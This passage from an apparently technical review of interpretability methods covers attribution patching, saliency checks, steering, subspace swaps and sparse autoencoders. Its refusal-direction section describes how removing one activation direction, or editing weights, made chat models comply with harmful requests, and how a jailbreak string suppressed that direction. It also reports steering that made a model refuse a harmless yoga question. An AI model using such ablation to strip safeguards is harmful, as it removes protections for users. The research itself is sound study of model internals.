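Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. The researcher ranks all components by the size of their estimated effects, then patches them exactly, starting from the top. This reveals overestimates but misses important components that ranked too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the untested components and calculate a plausible upper bound on the size of any missed effect. This calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which can fail when there are backups. They also expect the filter to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because the effects of larger replacements tend to be less linear.

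The exact measurements can also improve the estimates for components that weren't patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that, on a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components drawn evenly across the ranking and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component. It uses the remaining computing time to patch the highest-ranked components. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than patching only the highest-ranked ones in the same computing time.

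The correction needs the even sample, because basing it on the top-ranked neurons alone increased the error in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is even riskier. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

### Variation between prompts

A score that is accurate for one prompt may not hold for another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation.

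An average can be reliable despite that spread. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. Selecting connections by applying a cutoff to the averages is less reliable, because small changes can add or remove connections near the cutoff.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and reran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting lists using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two lists of ten connections with seven in common would score 7/13, or 0.54.

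Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the task about years, one version of EAP-IG selected 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Another version, which used a different replacement value and took the median across prompts instead of the sum, selected ten. The two selections shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with mismatches on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither can be treated as the only set of connections that matters.

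Méloux and colleagues advise reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a result stable.

### Scoring the input

The same mathematics gives scores for input features, such as pixels. A *saliency map* shows how sensitive the output is to each feature. In its simplest form, it uses the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Integrated gradients, originally a method for inputs, instead averages the derivative along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.

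Saliency maps that highlight the main object in a picture look convincing even if they reveal little about the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The other compares the original model's maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. If the maps hardly change, they cannot be explaining what the model learned. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

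The outcome of the weight test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, as did the ordinary gradient. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore pass on another. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. In the toy network, for example, the gradient at h1 depends on the weights but is misleadingly zero.

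A more basic limit applies to methods that measure from a distant baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

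Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a chosen range around its current value. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary throughout that range, and the baseline includes values outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

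Under these assumptions, no rule for choosing between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", can guarantee better results than random guessing if it uses only the scores. In the worst case over all such models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct verdict under each of the two behaviours. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin gives exactly 1.

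A model f with one feature shows why. Let the feature's current value be 1 and its baseline 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). If f(0) = f(1) = 1, the score is zero, even though f may be rising steeply at 1. If f(0) = 0 and f equals 1 everywhere near the current value, the score is 1, even though small changes to the feature don't affect the output. The score depends on f at the baseline, so it doesn't answer the user's question about small changes near the current value.

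Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on standard datasets, since real networks might not behave like the worst case. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

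Despite the theorem, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and for a linear model all these methods recover the right coefficients. The theorem also doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to estimate the effect of a single patch, because that question is about the difference between the two endpoints. For larger changes near the current input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model again.

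## Steering and subspace swaps: what a direction does

Patching usually replaces a whole activation, which carries many kinds of information. Two other methods act on a single direction. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, and *subspace patching* swaps only the part of an activation along a direction. Both can test narrower claims than ordinary patching, but a direction that changes the output may not be one the model normally uses.

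### Choosing a direction and adding it

A steering edit is

h ← h + αv

where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often compute v as a *difference of means*, the average activation on prompts with a concept minus the average on prompts without it. They can also use the weights of a probe, or one entry of a sparse dictionary.

A difference of means and a probe can give different directions on the same data. Suppose one unit holds the concept plus some noise, and a second unit holds only that noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). The second unit's average is the same with or without the concept, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would therefore lower the second unit, which the concept doesn't affect.

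In the toy network, the difference of means for c is (2, 2, 0). Start from c = −1, where h1 and h2 are both −1, and add s to each. The concept's contribution to the output, h1 + b, becomes

(s − 1)(2 − |s − 1|)

| Push s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to y | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −3 |

At s = 2, the push equals the difference of means and the output changes exactly as if c had become +1. At s = 3, the contribution is back to 0, and at s = 4 it is lower than at the start. These larger pushes give h1 and h2 values that no input produces, and the backup unit then counteracts the push. An experimenter who tried only s = 4 would conclude that the direction has the opposite effect.

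A successful push shows that this edit changes the output in the tested setting. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept there, since setting h3 to −3 also makes the toy network's output look as if c had changed sign. It also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. For refusal, Joshi and colleagues add that a successful push doesn't show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

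### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From these difference vectors, they kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. It had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

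Adding the vector at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction at every layer and token position made models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell consistently.

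Adding the direction shows that it can produce refusal, while removing it is evidence that the models normally depend on something along it. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of text that stopped refusals when appended to harmful prompts also lowered the activation along the direction to about the level seen on harmless prompts. This supports the second claim, though the experiment used only one such string.

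The effect of removing a direction can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights, then tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it.

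It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent harm or danger, and their prompts cannot settle this because the harmful requests were also the ones that models refused. Later work separates harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and that models could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had stopped them from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between two such directions in the GPT-OSS model, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

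Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used gradient descent to search for directions that, when added, made the model refuse harmless requests and, when removed, made it answer harmful ones without changing its other answers. They found cones of directions that control refusal. Any combination of a cone's perpendicular basis vectors controls refusal, as long as the weights are not negative.

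They also found that perpendicular directions can still interact. Because later layers are nonlinear, removing one direction early on can change how much those layers add along the other. Some directions passed a stricter test of independence. These results show that many edits can control refusal, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally uses all these directions, because the search selected them for their effect. Wang and Veitch's trained edits likewise worked even in randomly chosen heads.

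In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Steering Gemma-2-9B along any of the 11 raised its refusal rate to at least 92% on requests it should refuse and at least 93% on harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused; the one for incomplete requests, for example, produced short expressions of confusion.

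Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob. At these strengths, however, the model refuses nearly everything, which would make any effective directions look alike. They also report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence. Removing the directions gave different results. In Gemma, removing any one of them reversed at most 14.1% of refusals across all the categories, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of prompts from all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. One direction can therefore still control most refusals in that model if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough.

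### Steering compared with prompting

To control a model, the obvious alternative to steering is to ask for the desired behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its response to an ordinary instruction.

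A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it. They also measured how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

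| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means and linear probes detect concepts about equally well, but difference of means scores more than twice as high on steering, so detection performance is a poor guide to steering performance. Stronger steering made models worse at following the instruction, whichever method produced the direction. In the earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also made the concept less evident, much as in the toy network.

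Bhalla and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and steering. Their probes classified every training and test example correctly, but steering with them required large edits to make the model mention the topic. Prompting gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the interpretability methods. At its best strength, steering with a sparse autoencoder feature for yoga produced "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." The directions from sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those from the logit lens, even when both steered the model successfully, so successful steering does not identify a unique direction.

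If prompting controls a model better than steering with a direction does, that is a good reason not to use the direction for control. The comparison matters less when the goal is to find out what an activation does, because a prompt changes activations throughout the model and can't isolate one of them. The rankings also depend on how researchers choose and label the directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse features close to LoRA's score by using tagged Stack Exchange posts to choose and label them, though prompting still did better.

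### Swapping one part of an activation

In steering, the experimenter has to choose a strength. Subspace patching takes it from another run instead. For a direction v of length 1,

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The new activation has the source run's value along v and the base run's values in every perpendicular direction.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds v by training. The experimenter first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the algorithm could be "check whether the repeated name came first, then give the other name". Gradient descent then adjusts v until swapping along it changes the model's answer in the same way that changing the result of the first step would change the algorithm's answer. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the percentage of swaps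 after which the two answers match.

In the toy network, swapping h1 alone transfers c perfectly, and so does swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which changes h1 and h2 together. A perfect score therefore does not show whether h2 contributes to the normal computation.

### A swap that opens a new path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can also succeed through a path that is normally inactive. Their example is a small network with input x, three hidden units and an output:

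d = x  
m = 0  
r = x  
y = 2m + r

Changing d does not affect the output, and m is always 0, so x affects the output only through r. When x = −1, the activation (d, m, r) is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.

We now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using a source run with x = +1. The base activation has the value −1/√2 along v, and the source activation has 1/√2. The formula therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to the base activation, which gives (0, 1, −1) and an output of 2 − 1 = 1.

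This is the correct output for x = +1, so the swap looks like a success even though r has not changed. The swap transferred the difference in d between the two runs to m, which affects the output. Swapping d or m alone would not change the output, and neither would swapping both completely, which gives (1, 0, −1).

MLPs in real models have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for choosing between two names. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

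| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation did not weaken the right answer, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the swap was limited to the part of the direction that the output weights read. The three-unit example has the same pattern. In the residual stream, by contrast, swapping either the whole activation or the DAS direction had a large effect.

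Makelov and colleagues also show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit of the kind ROME makes. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had little effect.

### Whether such cases are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They point out that the small network can also be seen as computing x − x + x. To see this, rewrite its output as

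y = (d + m) − (d − m) + r

On normal inputs, d + m, d − m and r all equal x. The swap changes d + m but not the other two, so it acts on a real copy of the input that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this small network, but they find it implausible that real models would contain cancelling copies in every MLP between two components that communicate.

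Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of keeping only what the output weights read would wrongly reject r. The weights on (d, m, r) are (0, 2, 1), and the part of r's direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector produces only 20% of the original effect, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling it to that length restores the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The test can't distinguish the two here, but it can be informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

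The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers changed. They note that the logit difference can fall by half with little consequence, as when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP.

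Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model produce the source prompt's answer. Training on many examples and testing on new ones would give better evidence.

Wu and colleagues got similar accuracies when they repeated the name experiment, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the disagreement is mostly about what to conclude. The MLP direction can influence the answer, but swapping the whole MLP activation shows that the MLP's normal variation does not have this effect. The direction is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-2 ordinarily chooses the name.

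### When the search is too flexible

DAS searches only for linear directions, which limits the algorithms it can fit. With nonlinear maps, even a perfect score can support a false account. Suppose someone claims that the toy network first computes p = c·e, which shows whether c and e have the same sign, and then computes

y = c + 0.5·p·c

This gives the right output for all four inputs, because p·c = e. But the network never multiplies c by e, and no direction in its activation tracks p.

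A nonlinear map can still make the claim look correct. We can describe the activation as (h1, h2, h1·h3), whose third entry equals p. To change p, we replace that entry and convert back to the original units, which sets h3 to p·h1. If c = e = +1 and we change p to −1, h3 becomes −1 and the output is 0.5, as the false algorithm predicts. The output also matches the algorithm's prediction for the other three inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

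The multiplication happens in the map, not in the network. As long as the activations still distinguish the inputs, a sufficiently flexible map can do the same for almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs, because it can relabel the activations to suit the algorithm.

Lin and Liu therefore list as one assumption of alignment search that the alignments it finds are genuine rather than statistical artefacts. One way to test this is to run the same search with an algorithm known to be wrong, or on an untrained copy of the model. If the test search scores about as high as the original, the original score is not evidence that the model follows the proposed algorithm.

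## Sparse dictionaries: which concepts an unsupervised method finds

Probes, steering directions and alignment searches require someone to name the concept first. A researcher who never wonders whether a model tracks spelling mistakes won't collect the labelled examples needed to train a probe for them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns from unlabelled activations and produces a long list of candidate concepts, so it is most useful at the start of an investigation. But the list depends on the training procedure as well as the model, and an entry may not be a unit the model uses.

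### Splitting an activation into features

SAEs are a response to superposition, the proposal that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. This is plausible for text, since a passage usually involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

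An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation a into a much longer vector z, and the *decoder* rebuilds the activation from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)  
â = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one *feature*, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to minimise, on average over many activations,

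‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note that the decoder's directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, doubling their length and halving the activations would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

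This penalty also makes active features too weak. If a single feature points exactly along an activation of length √3, the loss is (√3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = √3 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this *shrinkage* in several ways. Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave values above it unchanged. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and need no penalty, while BatchTopK SAEs share a budget across a batch, so that some inputs can use more features than others. (Transcoders, a related design used in circuit analysis, predict a component's output from its input.)

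An SAE's design affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20, but only 23.4% with k = 50. An SAE can also reconstruct data well without finding the right features. In another test on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

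### Two exact dictionaries for the toy network

The toy network's hidden state is (c, c, e). One possible dictionary has four concept features, one for each sign of c and one for each sign of e. Their directions are ±(1, 1, 0)/√2 and ±(0, 0, 1). Another has four conjunction features, one for each pair of values, with directions (c, c, e)/√3. A ReLU encoder can compute the activations for either dictionary, and both rebuild every state exactly. For c = e = +1:

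(1, 1, 1) = √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 + 1 · (0, 0, 1)  
(1, 1, 1) = √3 · (1, 1, 1)/√3

| Dictionary | Active features | Sum of activations | Output after removing a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | "c is +1" and "e is +1" | √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 | 0.5 if the feature for c is removed |
| Conjunctions | "c and e are both +1" | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 0 |

The sums are the same for the other three inputs, so the sparsity penalty favours the conjunctions. No dictionary that rebuilds the states exactly can give a smaller sum, because the activations of directions with length 1 must add up to at least the length of the state, which is √3.

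A researcher who searched the conjunction dictionary for c would not find it, although the network uses c and a probe can read it perfectly. The lack of a feature for a concept therefore does not show that the network lacks the concept. The choice of dictionary also changes the result of an ablation. Removing the active conjunction feature lowers the output from 1.5 to 0, a drop that combines the effects of c and e.

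Even the concept dictionary does not match the network's units. Its feature for c combines h1 with h2, the backup unit that normally has no effect on the output. The two units have the same value in every recorded activation, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

The size of a dictionary limits how many combinations of concepts can have their own features. Ten concepts with two values each need 20 features if each value has its own feature, but 1,024 if each combination of values has one. Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

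### Missing, split and absorbed features

According to Lin and Liu, causal claims about SAE features depend on four assumptions: the dictionary recovers the model's true features, no feature can be divided into simpler ones, each feature stands for one coherent concept, and the dictionary includes every feature that matters causally. Joshi and colleagues point out that training alone supports a much weaker claim, that the features describe the data sparsely and reconstruct it well.

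Earlier work found that a feature in a small dictionary can *split* into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If larger dictionaries only split features, a small dictionary would cover the same concepts as a large one, but in less detail.

Leask and colleagues tested this with dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They compared each feature in a dictionary of 1,536 with its nearest match in a dictionary of 768, and called it novel if the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was 0.7 or less. By this measure, 657 features (43%) were novel, including one that was active on "make sure". Lin and Liu give the share as about a third. Bussmann and Leask give 35% in the summary of their earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*,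 but their count for this pair in the same post is also 657.

Next, the researchers added the larger dictionary's features one at a time to the smaller dictionary. Of the 657 novel features, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the smaller dictionary already represented most of what they added. The researchers call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, but the reconstruction results show that the smaller dictionary was missing information regardless of where the threshold is set.

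Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be divided further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. GPT-4o-mini correctly picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time when given descriptions of the parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions leave out a lot. They also do not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

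How many features two dictionaries share depends on the model as well as the dictionaries' size. In the GPT-2 experiments, 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. But for Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30% of their features.

*Absorption* occurs when a feature seems to track a general concept but is inactive on some examples because a more specific feature covers them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of features in Gemma-2-9B that fits this pattern. One was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason it favours conjunctions. If the direction for "state" also includes the information that the word starts with "sta", one active feature can replace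 two.

Anyone using the first feature to detect words starting with "sta" would miss "state", and describing each feature correctly on its own would not reveal the gap. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study assigned at most 57 of 16,384 features to arbitrary splits like this one. But they looked for splits mainly among features with similar directions and left most of the labelling to a classifier, so the number is uncertain.

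### How features get their labels

A trained SAE identifies its features only by number. To label a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. For example, a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably responds to spelling mistakes. Because dictionaries often contain tens of thousands of features, a language model usually writes the labels.

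A second model then tests each description by using it to predict when the feature is active. In *detection*, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activated the feature. A high score means that the description predicts the feature's activity on the passages tested, but the score does not measure what the feature does to the output.

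Testing a feature's label on random passages can miss errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither, so it would be very unlikely to show that a label mentioning only Socrates is incomplete. Tests need passages that activate the feature at different strengths, as well as similar passages that do not activate it.

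A simple average of the scores over a dictionary can also be misleading, because it weights all features equally even though a few are active much more often than others. In the hundreds of SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The features that contributed most tended to be less interpretable and more redundant.

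Kim and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgement on an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Three experts each spent about two hours inspecting features and descriptions of those features written by three language models. Each expert assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest of the dictionary. By these estimates, 45% to 51% of the features had good descriptions. Most of the others were active on passages with no clear pattern, a problem that better descriptions could not fix.

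These totals are rough because the classifier's labels matched a reference set much less closely than the experts' labels did. The comparison with automatic scores is more informative. A procedure that used only numerical thresholds judged 58% of the patternless features in the reference set to be well explained. One of the researchers prepared that set with help from a language model, so it is useful for comparison but is not an independent ground truth.

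### Good labels from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high label scores depend on anything the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and to complete the fuzzing test.

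The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings. Their scores overlapped at 6.9 billion parameters and were further apart in smaller models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

The labels for random models may still be correct. A random network gives the same word a similar activation each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it. The researchers also suggest that text itself has a sparse structure, which random weights may preserve.

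The number of distinct tokens that activated each feature did differ between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in later layers still mostly responded to one token or a few. Training therefore changed the features in a way that the label scores did not reflect. As with probes, showing that a feature reflects learning requires comparing the model with a random copy.

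### SAE probes and ordinary probes

If SAE features match a model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and generalise better than one that uses whole activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on SAE features of the last token's activation. It used only the features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The alternatives were five ordinary methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

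Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result would make SAE probes look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

| Condition | Result for SAE probes |
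|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average performance fell slightly |
| Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Between 5% and 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful average gain |
| Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Test prompts unlike the training prompts (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

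The researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression when labels were flipped or prompts were unfamiliar, because validation data would have been unreliable in those cases.

In one of the tests on unfamiliar prompts, an SAE probe had to detect the phrase "living room" after the language of the sentences was changed. The probe used eight features, including one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024. The labels therefore helped improve this SAE probe, but the improvement doesn't mean it is better than an ordinary probe.

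SAE probes also initially seemed better at combining information from many tokens, but an ordinary probe with attention over the tokens reduced the gap. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs faded once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They tested whether probes for harmful intent in users' prompts still worked on prompts unlike the training data. SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

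These studies are good evidence against using an SAE as the default way to detect a known concept. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, while an SAE probe can use only what the dictionary represents and loses anything in the reconstruction error. SAE probes were expected to generalise better because the dictionaries were thought to contain the model's own concepts, so the results also count against that view of current dictionaries. The studies do not test whether an SAE can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

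### Choosing features for steering

SAEs have also done badly in steering comparisons. Their features did worse than a difference of means in AxBench, and Lamsiyah and colleagues report a larger gap on a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed on the original activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE activations. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

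*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the usual way of choosing features is partly to blame. Researchers often pick a feature because of the text that activates it, but that feature may have little effect on what the model writes. Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature two scores, one for how well it captures a pattern in the input and one for how clearly it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods.

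This is a good reason not to judge a whole dictionary by features chosen by their input labels. It also means that, without a separate test, we shouldn't expect a feature with a label such as "mentions of anger" to make a model write angrily.

### Open-ended discovery

The best case for using SAEs is when researchers can't specify in advance what they are looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study that used SAE features to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and another that found misaligned features in a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer). These are individual case studies with baselines of varying quality, so they show that SAEs can help, but not how often.

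Simpler methods may also lead to some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality data in their datasets. The features seemed useful, but simple methods without SAEs produced similar results.

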